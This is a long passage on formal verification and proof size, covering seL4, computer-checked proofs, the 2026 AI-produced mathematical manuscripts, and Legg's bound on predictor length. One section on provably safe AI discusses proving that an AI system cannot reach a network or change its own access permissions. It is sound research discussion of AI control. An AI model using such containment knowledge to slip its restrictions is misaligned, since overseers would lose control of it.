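In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted that work of this kind would convince nobody. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a proof by reading it, teaching it, looking for mistakes in it and using it in their own work. They expected a correctness proof for a real program to be so long and dull that nobody would do any of this, and so the proof would give no more confidence than the program did.

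Printed out, the 2009 seL4 proof would fill about 3,500 pages, a stack half a metre high. Klein admits in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that it was too large for any one team member to keep in their head, and far too large to check by hand. On a mailing list for operating-system developers, Mc Guire (2009) wondered in *seL4 kernel is formally verified* whether the team had replaced the complexity of 7,500 lines of code with something even more complex.

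But unlike an error in the 7,500 lines of code, which can crash the machine, an error in the 165,000 lines of proof makes the checker reject the proof. Readers therefore don't have to look for invalid steps themselves, a task during which their attention could lapse. Isabelle can also write out a proof in full detail for a separate checker, which is small and simple enough for people to inspect.

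Mathematicians read proofs partly to find out why a theorem is true, which a proof checker's approval doesn't explain. The seL4 engineers learned a good deal about their kernel by working out its invariants, but someone who only runs the checker learns only that the kernel meets its specification.

De Millo and his co-authors also asked what programmers would learn from a verifier's output that their program was correct. They would learn that it matched a formal specification, but not whether it was safe to rely on. A better checker would not resolve that objection, because it concerns the specification, which people still have to read.

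### What people still have to read

The seL4 project warns on its website that a formal proof establishes exactly what somebody stated, which may not be what they meant or wanted. Even a specification for sorting can be incomplete. It might require the output to be in ascending order, to have the same length as the input, and to contain only numbers that occur in the input. A routine that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 meets all three requirements. A tired reader could easily miss that the specification must also require each number to occur as often in the output as in the input.

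seL4's abstract specification is much harder to judge than that. Klein and colleagues respond to a "cynic" who complains that the proof only shows that the code and the specification have the same bugs. They concede the point, but reply that the specification is one third the size of the C code when both are in the same notation, and works with simpler concepts. It also excludes whole classes of error, such as stray pointers. This makes the reader's job easier, but since specifications grow in proportion to code, a very large program would still have a very large one.

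The team responded by proving shorter statements about the specification, such as integrity and confidentiality, which a person can read and debate without following every system call. These statements still depend on a model of the machine. The model in the 2017 account does not include time, so the confidentiality proof does not rule out timing leaks, in which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take.

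Verification can also be limited to the part of a system that matters most. Klein describes a device that lets one terminal connect to either of two secret networks but must never pass information between them. It contains copies of Linux with about a million lines of code each. The kernel keeps them apart, so the only other component that has to be trusted is a manager of about 2,000 lines. In a later test on an unmanned Boeing helicopter, a team of professional attackers had complete control of a Linux system running on seL4 but could not break out to affect the rest of the aircraft. This does not prove security, as the 2017 paper notes, but it does suggest that the specified boundary was useful, without anyone having to specify what Linux would do behind it.

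### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the obvious way to reduce the work of a proof was to automate it. Some verification tools, such as Dafny, search for most of the proof once a programmer has supplied the specification and a few hints. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced users and report that such tools remain rare in ordinary software development because they still take so much effort to use.

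Language models can now supply many of the hints, and often the program as well. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant in which the author must supply more of the argument. On a separate set of Dafny programs that lacked only their proofs, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

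These were mostly small, self-contained tasks, and newer models may do better. The results are weak evidence of how models would perform on a kernel, where one new invariant can require changes to thousands of lines of existing proof. But the checker makes AI-written proofs unusually easy to accept. If it passes a proof and the specification has not changed, people don't need to trust the model or follow its reasoning.

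The seL4 team made about 300 changes to the kernel's abstract specification while proving that the executable specification matched it. Roughly half of the changes at this stage corrected real mistakes, and the rest made the proof easier. If an AI system did the same work, someone would have to decide whether each proposed change fixed the specification or weakened it.

Even if AI systems took over all 11 person-years of seL4's proof, which is an optimistic assumption, people would still have to write the abstract specification, which took four person-months. For a program ten times as large, the specification would take a little over three person-years if specifications keep growing in proportion to code. The effort of the proof, by contrast, seems to grow with the square of program size, so automating it would remove the strongest part of the bounded-effort argument. Strange Attractor's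 *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* similarly concludes that more advanced AI could remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to verification.

### AI systems with proved safety properties

Some researchers want to use the same division of labour to control AI itself. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) propose that people should run powerful AI systems, and the hardware under them, only with a proof that they meet human-written requirements. Finding such a proof may be far beyond any person, but an untrusted AI system could find it and a simple checker could confirm it. No system, however intelligent, can do what a valid proof rules out, if the proof's assumptions are true.

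In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe three components that a safety guarantee for an AI system would need. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it fails to. seL4 has a counterpart for each component, but its world model only has to describe a processor.

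A requirement that a DNA synthesis machine never produce a sequence on a certain list is easy to state, because it only concerns strings of letters. A requirement that it never produce anything dangerous to people needs a model of human biology good enough to predict the effects of sequences that nobody has seen. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) raises this kind of objection to the whole programme of using formal verification to make AI safe. He argues that proofs are about symbols, while the threats that worry people most involve biological and social systems that nobody can model or measure precisely enough for a proof to settle what will happen.

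Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be incomplete. It can treat anything it cannot predict as unsafe, or carry its uncertainty into the final bound. This works well where caution does little to limit a system's usefulness. A robot arm, for example, can stop whenever a person might be within reach. But an adviser on medicine or economic policy would have to stay silent most of the time, since almost any advice could do harm under some hypothesis that the model has not excluded. The bound is also only as good as the range of hypotheses that people thought to include, which is much the same difficulty that Parnas saw with enemy decoys.

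The most promising applications are therefore close to what seL4 already does. Proving that an AI system cannot reach a network or alter its own access permissions requires a model of computers, not of society. Such a proof could be very valuable, but it would not cover the effects the system has through the channels it is allowed to use. If it can send text to people, the consequences depend on what those people do next, which nobody has a specification for.

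## A 200-terabyte proof and algorithms too large for any mind

The seL4 proof was too long for any one of its writers to keep in mind, but people wrote it and could explain its parts. In 2016 a computer produced a far longer proof that no person wrote or could read. It concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The question is whether every whole number from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for an answer. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is possible for n up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on.

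### How the triples proof works

Proving the first half of the theorem takes only one example, a colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 that a computer can check in a second. Proving the second half requires ruling out every colouring of the numbers up to 7,825. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ of these, a number with 2,356 digits.

Heule and colleagues turned the question into a logical formula with one true-or-false variable for each number, true for red and false for blue. The formula requires each triple to have at least one red member and at least one blue. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy such a formula, can then search for a colouring.

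There are 9,472 triples among the numbers up to 7,825. Some can be ignored, because a number that belongs to only one triple can always take a colour that keeps that triple from being all red or all blue. Removing these triples, and then any others that had become removable, left 7,336 triples and 3,745 numbers. A valid colouring also stays valid if red and blue are swapped throughout, so the team fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that appears in the most triples.

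Each guess about a colour forces others. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5² + 12² = 13². The search can abandon a set of guesses as soon as some number would have to be both colours, so it helps to start with the numbers that most constrain the rest. One program split the problem this way into a million cases, each fixing the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers. It then split those into billions of smaller cases, which a second program solved. The team estimated that the job would take 300,000 hours of processor time with the standard rule for choosing guesses. A rule tuned to this problem cut that to about 35,000 hours, or two days on 800 cores.

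The record of everything the solver deduced came to almost 200 terabytes. It was still 14 terabytes after compression, so the team published a 68-gigabyte list of the cases instead. Anyone can regenerate the proof from the list in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000.

Most lines of the proof rule out some combination of colours. To check such a line, a program assumes the combination and works out which other colours it forces until it reaches a contradiction. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) simplified this by listing, for each line, the earlier lines it depends on and the order in which to use them. Their checking method fits in 25 lines of Python. They also wrote a version in the proof assistant Coq, proved that it never accepts a bad refutation, and ran it on a regenerated copy of the triples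 proof. The run took 2,608 days of processor time, and all million cases passed.

The check assumes that the formula correctly expresses the question about triples. Heule and colleagues wrote the formula with a 19-line program, which is short enough for a person to read.

Their paper also gives a partial explanation. In every successful colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have the same colour, while 625 and 7,800 both have the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², so 7,825 cannot have either colour. This argument is easy to follow, but the paper shows only by further computation that those four numbers are always coloured this way.

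### Algorithms larger than a mind

About five years before the triples proof, the computer scientist Luther Tychonievich argued that most algorithms will always be too large for anyone to understand, even if people can run them and prove them correct. He uses "understand" to mean fitting all of something into the mind at once, which is more than memorising it. People use abstractions to understand large systems in this way. For example, a physicist thinks of a gas, and a rule connecting it to its molecules, instead of countless air molecules. The gas and the rule are each smaller ideas than the original, so the abstraction reduces the system's conceptual size.

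Tychonievich then needs two premises. The first is that, whatever abstractions people have, the minimal conceptual size of systems has no upper limit. He calls his reasons hand-wavy. There seems to be no most complicated idea. Dividing a system into fewer parts tends to make the connections between them more complicated. And someone could join millions of parts at random, leaving none of the patterns that abstractions rely on. The second premise is that every mind has a capacity, although a fuzzy one. It follows that some algorithms are too large for any mind. He places these outside computer science because he thinks a science has to provide understanding.

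He says "most" algorithms because there are more large things than small ones. He argues that new abstractions would not change this, because any method of compression either loses distinctions that matter or makes at least as many things larger as it makes smaller. He does not think teams help either. He asks what it would mean for two people to understand a system together if neither understands it alone. They could make correct statements about it without understanding why the statements were correct.

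His postulate leaves open whether some problems that people define have only solutions larger than a mind. He imagined researchers at a conference presenting a program that solves SAT problems quickly and admitting that they had no idea how it worked. In a milder case, the incomprehensible program would be only somewhat faster than the best one people could understand. After reading about the triples proof, he calculated that reading the proof itself at a megabyte a day would take him more than 500,000 years. He concluded that such programs were more likely to exist than he had thought.

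### Does the argument work?

Tychonievich's claim about most algorithms gives every algorithm the same weight, although people want only a tiny fraction of them. The claim may not even be true, because most algorithms may be little more than long tables of answers, which are as easy to understand as the program that stores a million coin tosses. We may not know why a particular answer in the table is yes, but if the table is random, there is no reason to find. The abundance of long programs therefore doesn't show that most programs are too complex for anyone to understand.

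The compression argument is also too strong. A code can shorten a thousand descriptions by one step each while lengthening only one other. New abstractions could therefore make many useful systems easier to understand and only a few unwanted ones harder to understand.

His view of teams seems right for a system whose behaviour depends on all its parts at once, but much of mathematics would fail the same standard. The classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, rests on hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. Specialists can explain how their part works and what it takes from the others, and it would be odd to call the result incomprehensible because nobody knows all of it. Dividing the work does have a drawback. Mathematicians announced the classification complete in the early 1980s, but one large part remained unfinished until 2004.

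The triples proof is weaker evidence for Tychonievich's argument than its length suggests. As he acknowledged, it is a proof, not an algorithm. People designed and understand the programs that produced it, and running them again regenerates the proof, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny compared with 200 terabytes.

Nobody has shown that the theorem lacks a short proof. Heule and colleagues asked whether a human-readable proof exists or whether their huge list of cases is the best possible. Searching for a short proof by trying every possible text is hopeless, even if the proof would fit on one page.

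There may be no deeper reason for the limit of 7,825 than the way those particular triples overlap, in which case a list of cases is as good an explanation as anyone will get. Even then, a short argument might show that two colours must fail somewhere, without identifying the number at which they fail. Heule and colleagues conjecture that there is a limit for any number of colours. They add that the proofs for individual cases might grow so quickly that the general statement could not be proved from the standard axioms of set theory.

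### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had begun to argue about unreadable proofs 40 years earlier. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. If some maps needed five, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries, and that any map containing one of these could be replaced by a smaller map that still needed five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the first map was the smallest. A person can follow this strategy, but a computer spent over a thousand hours checking the arrangements.

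The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it works. Nobody had surveyed this one, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on evidence that the computer was reliable, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians with a colleague called Simon, so brilliant that they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, except that we have evidence for trusting the computer.

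Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On that view, computers only gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs. Later work supports Teller on reliability. In the 1990s four mathematicians reduced the list of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the whole theorem that could be checked by Coq, a general-purpose proof checker. People then had to trust Coq, which many others had used, instead of programs written for this one theorem. But a checker doesn't show its users why the theorem is true, so that part of Tymoczko's complaint still applies.

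### 722 manuscripts at once

Today's AI models resemble Simon more closely than the computers of 1976 did. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits them to an unreleased internal model. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean.

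OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. It also reports that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. The company said its own audit had found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

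Outside checking has been slower. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts near his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of the seven had a Lean proof. The article also reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about those that Lean has not checked, which are more than half.

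AI systems can also review proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, but their approval is much weaker evidence of correctness than a proof checker's. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a tool, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes. Experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions still held after correction. In another case, three AI reviews found nothing wrong with a repaired proof, and OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it.

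A valid Lean proof may not match the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen believes that the code does contain a solution. If he is right, the theorem is proved, but anyone who reads the paper to learn why the Lean proof works will learn the wrong argument.

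### Checked but not understood

One of the manuscripts, which has a Lean certificate, claims a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are intractable even to approximate well. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model to state what a central construction achieved, and Astra had to combine claims from all over the paper to do so.

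Those reactions came within a day, so they are not evidence that the proof is too large for anyone to understand. Moshkovitz herself suspected there might be a proof using a more natural construction. The release also includes a possible example of Tychonievich's milder case. Aaronson lists a method for multiplying two n × n matrices in about n²·²⁵ steps, down from the previous record of about n²·³⁷³. If nobody ever works out why it works, people will have to choose, at least in theory, between the faster method and one they understand.

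There is some evidence that the AI proofs are harder to read than they need to be. A lemma is a kind of abstraction, because it lets a mathematician prove something once and then use it without thinking about the details. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and measured how much they benefited from this. He calculated how far each proof could shrink if every repeated piece appeared only once, and how much of that saving the proof achieved. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of it, against 73% for mathlib, Lean's main library, most of which people wrote. Among proofs that did not use automated search, the figures were 55% and 86%. In addition, 40% of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, against 13% in mathlib. These figures measure formal text, not a reader's effort, but they suggest that some of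 the length is unnecessary.

Mathematicians can use a result before they understand it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, had removed technical difficulties from his own work. But he did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report from late November. Nobody had finished checking the proof either.

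Later, in October, OpenAI announced that its model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof has about a million lines in Lean and 1,147 pages in prose. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked only whether the Lean statement matched the problem, and said of the prose version, "we do not claim to fully understand" it. That match is the part that people most need to check, but agreeing on the statement was difficult too. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a commentary on the release, rejects the claim that the result solves half of the official prize problem.

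The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to state: apart from some known exceptions, all the zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of it found with the company's Claude model. The proof has 17 million lines, about 100 times as many as people wrote for the proof of seL4. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and announced the next day that every step was valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. They expected to spend months looking for the ideas in the proof.

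Those 17 million lines don't show that the hypothesis has no proof short enough for a person to read. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof without AI. Other mathematicians had been reading it for months and had not yet established whether it was correct.

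## A predictor for every simple sequence, and why it must be long

In 2006 Legg proved that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. This sets a lower bound on the program's length. Because the result covers every possible program for the task, it is the clearest argument available that a task requires a program of some minimum length.

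Legg started from a theory of prediction by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Roughly, its predictions are based on every program that could have produced the data so far, with more weight on shorter ones. The theory takes a few lines of mathematics to state, and its predictions quickly become accurate for any sequence that a program can generate. But no computer can carry it out. Legg wanted to know whether a method that computers can run might be just as simple and almost as general.

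### What counts as learning

Legg considers infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A predictor is a program that reads the start of a sequence and guesses the next symbol. It must output a guess whatever it reads, but it has unlimited time, memory and data.

A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses. In symbols, p learns the sequence x₁x₂x₃… if there is a number m such that

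p(x₁…x_k) = x_{k+1} for every k ≥ m.

Nobody has to know what m is. The standard is lenient, and very short predictors can meet it for some very complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is all 0s from some point on. If a million coin tosses come first, the program makes about half a million mistakes and then no more.

A slightly longer program learns every sequence that repeats a fixed block, even if the block is a gigabyte of random data. It finds the shortest block whose repetition fits all the symbols so far, and guesses that the repetition will continue. Any wrong block length eventually conflicts with the data, so the program reaches the right one after finitely many mistakes.

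No predictor can learn every sequence a program can generate, because for any predictor there is a simple way to construct a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong.

### Turning a predictor against itself

The predictor `repeat_last` below first guesses 0, then always guesses that the next symbol will be the same as the last one. The function `defeat` takes any predictor and prints the opposite of each guess.

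```
def repeat_last(seen):
    if seen == []:
        return 0
    return seen[-1]

def defeat(predictor):
    seen = []
    while True:
        bit = 1 - predictor(seen)
        print(bit)
        seen.append(bit)
```

With `repeat_last` as the predictor, the first steps are:

| Symbols so far | Guess | Next symbol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

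The result is 101010…, one of the simplest sequences there are, and `repeat_last` never gets a symbol right.

The block-finding predictor learns that sequence easily, but `defeat` works on this predictor too. Suppose it also starts by guessing 0, so the first symbol is 1. It then guesses another 1, so the next symbol is 0. After 10, the shortest block that fits is 10 itself, so it guesses 1 and the next symbol is 0. After 100, the shortest block is 100, and it guesses 1 again. The sequence is a 1 followed by endless 0s, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong, while a program that always guesses 0 would make only one mistake.

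The code of `defeat` is the same for every predictor, so it adds the same few bits, c, each time. If K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as p, then the sequence that defeats p has a complexity of at most K(p) + c.

The problem remains even if the predictor guesses at random. If it gives each symbol a probability, a program can estimate those probabilities by simulation and always print the less likely symbol, so the predictor does no better than coin tosses.

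### How long a general predictor must be

Since no predictor can learn every sequence, Legg asked for one that learns all the simple ones. Let Cₙ be the set of sequences with a complexity of at most n bits. Suppose that p learns every sequence in Cₙ:

1. Inverting p's guesses produces a sequence w that p does not learn.
2. Since p learns everything in Cₙ, w is not in Cₙ, so its complexity is greater than n.
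3. The complexity of w is at most K(p) + c.
4. Therefore K(p) is greater than n − c.

If c is 1,000 bits, for example, a predictor for all sequences of up to a million bits of complexity must be at least 999,000 bits long.

Legg also proved that a predictor of nearly this length exists. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. The predictor contains the number h and does the following after reading k symbols:

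1. It runs all programs of at most n bits side by side.
2. It stops when h of them have each printed k + 1 symbols.
3. Among those h, it looks for one whose first k symbols match the sequence so far, and outputs that program's next symbol. If none matches, it outputs 0.

Programs that print for a while and then stop can cause wrong guesses early on. But there are only finitely many of them, so for large enough k the h programs in step 2 are exactly the ones that print forever. Every sequence in Cₙ comes from one of these. Programs that print different sequences disagree at some point, so once k is large enough, only programs for the right sequence match, and every guess is correct.

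The number h is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, so writing it takes about n + 1 bits, plus about 2 log₂(n + 1) more to mark where it ends. For n = 1,000, that is 1,021 bits in addition to the fixed instructions. The shortest predictor for Cₙ is therefore at least n − c bits long and at most n + 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant.

This result supplies premise M2 of the minimal-program argument for any length. If people can write or understand programs only up to some length H, then every predictor for Cₙ is longer than H when n is well above H. Legg extends the result to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring a reward.

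Premise M3, that people cannot understand programs above the ceiling, is much weaker. Legg's predictor has three steps, and one paragraph is enough to explain why it works. Nearly all its length comes from the number h, which, like a stored list of coin tosses, makes the program longer but no harder to understand. The difficulty is finding h. If the value in the program is too large, step 2 never ends, and if it is too small, step 2 can stop before the right program has printed its next symbol.

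Legg concluded that highly general predictors would be very hard to analyse mathematically, and that people would have to develop them mainly by experiment. The predictors' length alone does not show this, but he had a stronger argument.

### Proving that a predictor works

Legg adapted the search in Chaitin's theorem. His version looks for a proof that some program p learns every sequence in Cₙ, and prints the first such p it finds.

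Suppose the proof checker and the search routine take 10,000 bits, and the number n takes a few dozen more. If the search succeeded, the p it printed would have a complexity of little more than 10,000 bits, because the search program produces it. But a predictor for this Cₙ must have a complexity of nearly a million bits. So the search never succeeds, and the system contains no proof that any particular program learns every sequence in Cₙ. The same reasoning works for every n above some threshold, although a suitable predictor exists for each such n.

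Legg put the threshold "in the order of 1000" bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, but gave no calculation. A thousand bits is 125 characters of text, or about two lines of code. If he is right, nobody can prove, for any specific program, that it learns all the sequences that two-line programs generate.

Everything in Legg's predictor is known except h, which lies between 0 and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. Despite the theorem, anyone can write down a recipe for listing all 2ⁿ⁺¹ candidates, one for each possible value of h, and prove that the list contains a predictor for Cₙ, but nobody can prove which one works. For n = 1,000, there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ candidates.

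A program also cannot avoid choosing among the candidates by running them all and using the guesses of whichever has made the fewest mistakes. Such a program would be short, so it cannot learn every sequence in Cₙ. It fails because candidates with too large a value of h never output a guess, and no general method can distinguish them from candidates that are merely slow.

### The sequences that need a long predictor

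A predictor for Cₙ has to learn every sequence in the set. Legg looked for individual sequences that make the length necessary, and constructed some that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. The construction counts the mistakes each of those predictors has made. At every step it picks the predictor with the fewest mistakes and makes the next symbol the opposite of that predictor's guess. None of these predictors can stop making mistakes for good, because the others' counts would rise until its own was the lowest, and it would then get the next symbol wrong. Such a sequence has a complexity of only about n + 2 log₂ n bits.

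Such sequences are extraordinarily slow to compute. Legg proved this by describing one fixed, short program that learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can reach in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, at least from some point on. After reading n symbols, the predictor works as follows:

1. It runs every program of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps.
2. It keeps those that have printed at least n + 1 symbols, with the first n matching the sequence so far.
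3. It takes the first of these in order of length, and outputs its next symbol.

Suppose q is a fast enough program for the sequence. Only finitely many programs come before q in the order, and each of them either prints the same sequence or eventually stops matching it. Once all the programs of the second kind have stopped matching, every guess is right.

The time limit allows 2¹⁰⁰ steps for the hundredth symbol, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. Any program that computes a sequence no short predictor can learn must exceed this limit again and again. Legg adds that even a limit of 2 to the power 2ⁿ would give the same result. So nobody will ever compute very far into the sequences that force a predictor to be long.

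The fixed predictor also has a proof that it works, about half a page long. This is possible because its task is narrower than the one in Legg's unprovability theorem. It has to predict only the sequences of a certain complexity that some program can generate within a time limit, rather than all sequences of that complexity. This restriction is enough to make the predictor both short and possible to prove correct.

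But this predictor is too slow to use. After 30 symbols it has to run about two billion programs for about two billion steps each, which would take 146 years at a billion steps per second. Any predictor fast enough to use fails on some sequences. If it takes a second per guess, inverting its guesses produces a sequence at about one symbol per second, and the predictor guesses every symbol wrong.

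Legg observes that his lower bound therefore still holds if the measure of complexity includes running time. A very general predictor must then be complex by that measure, but it can be slow instead of long. His theorem does not show whether a predictor that is both fast and general enough for practical purposes has to be long. He suggests limiting the predictors as well as the sequences and measuring how quickly the predictors learn, but warns that this would be much harder to analyse.

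### Short programs that produce long ones

A common reply to arguments like Legg's is that people can write a short program that finds or learns the long one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an extreme example in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves and a civilisation spreads across many galaxies. Everything in that universe follows from the program, so by Kolmogorov's measure the civilisation and all its science together contain at most 400 bits.

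Yudkowsky was attacking a different argument, that an AI system cannot improve itself without outside information because it cannot raise its own Kolmogorov complexity. This argument relies on a bound much like Legg's, under which a program that solves the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops) for all machines up to a certain size must be about that large itself. Yudkowsky calls it a "non-sequitur" to infer that more complexity means more ability, because a program can gain complexity by storing random bits, which doesn't make it better at mathematics. The bound is also only an upper limit on what a program of a given size can do, and he would be astonished if a 500-state machine solved the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states.

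Legg's theorem likewise shows that length is necessary for a certain kind of generality in prediction, not that it is sufficient. The theorem would also apply to the imagined civilisation. If somebody turned it into a predictor, inverting its guesses would give a sequence that it failed to learn, though a program of little more than 400 bits could generate it. Yudkowsky accepts this kind of limit, and notes that some 400-bit machines would baffle even a civilisation that came from a 400-bit machine. The civilisation would still be far more capable than any person at almost everything else. Learning every sequence in Cₙ is therefore a much stronger requirement than intelligence, and a lower bound on the length of programs that can do it is not a lower bound on the length of intelligent programs.

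Another version of the reply uses a program that searches for a superintelligent program, meaning one far better than people at intellectual work. It could go through all possible programs in order of length, give each one a series of hard problems, and print the first that solves enough of them. It would have to run the candidates side by side, since some never stop. The search program might take less than a megabyte, and whatever it prints can hardly be more complex than the search program itself. So if tests can identify a superintelligent program, some superintelligent program has low Kolmogorov complexity, even if its source code is very long.

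A program that only stores the right answers in a table could also pass the tests. Adding more problems would make the table longer, so the search would reach a compact general method first, if one exists. In practice there would be far too many programs to try, as in the search that Lewis considered. The search also needs a test that a computer can carry out, and no such test exists for Legg's task. If one did, a short search program could print a predictor for Cₙ, which would contradict the lower bound. And if people want a superintelligent program that is safe as well as capable, the tests must define safety, so people would still face the problem of writing a specification.

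The low complexity of the result is also little evidence of whether anybody can use it. A comment quoted in *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, an online discussion, illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero after one game and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games have almost the same complexity, because about four characters of source code specify the number of games. But the version trained on 10²⁰ games plays far better, and someone who has only the source code must wait for all those games to be played before they can use it.

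### How short could a learner be?

These replies allow for a short program that becomes intelligent, but they don't show how short it could be in practice. Like Cherniak, Nielsen tries to estimate this from genetics, in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to an online textbook on neural networks. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million positions. Each position holds one of four bases, which takes two bits to specify, so the difference comes to 250 million bits. Nielsen assumes for the sake of argument that half of it concerns the brain. That leaves 125 million bits, as much information as 25 million words of English, or about 30 King James Bibles.

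Nielsen compares this with the brain's wiring. There are about 100 trillion connections between neurons, and describing each one with ten numbers would take about 70 quadrillion bits. The genes are about half a billion times shorter, so they can't specify the connections one by one. He thinks specialists could collectively understand a text the length of the genetic difference.

As he says, the estimate could be too high or too low. Much of the difference may be fine-tuning, but chimpanzees are already capable thinkers, and the calculation leaves out everything that human brains share with theirs.

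The biological evidence on simplicity is mixed too. In an experiment published in 2000, Mriganka Sur's team rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That part developed a disorderly version of the structures that normally process vision, and the ferrets learned to respond to lights. This suggests that different parts of the brain may share a method of learning, but the tests covered only crude aspects of sight. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, however, pointed out that the brain has hundreds of distinct regions, and he thought intelligence came from this diversity and not from any single principle. Nielsen replies that the regions could still have grown from common principles.

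Nielsen doubted that anyone would ever find an AI program of at most a thousand lines that could at least match human thought. He still thought researchers should act as if one existed, because they would learn from the search how to write a longer one.

### A few hundred lines and 124 million parameters

Programs that train language models show more clearly what a short learner can do. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters are numbers that start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time to improve the predictions. The parameters determine the procedure that the trained network carries out. Nobody writes this procedure, which is called the learned algorithm.

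Karpathy's *nanoGPT* provides a training program in two files of about 300 lines each. One defines the network and the other trains it. The program takes about four days on eight graphics processors to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. This version has 124 million parameters, or about 200,000 for every line of the program. A programmer can read the 600 lines in an afternoon, but reading the parameters at one per second, eight hours a day, would take nearly 12 years, and the reader still wouldn't know what they do.

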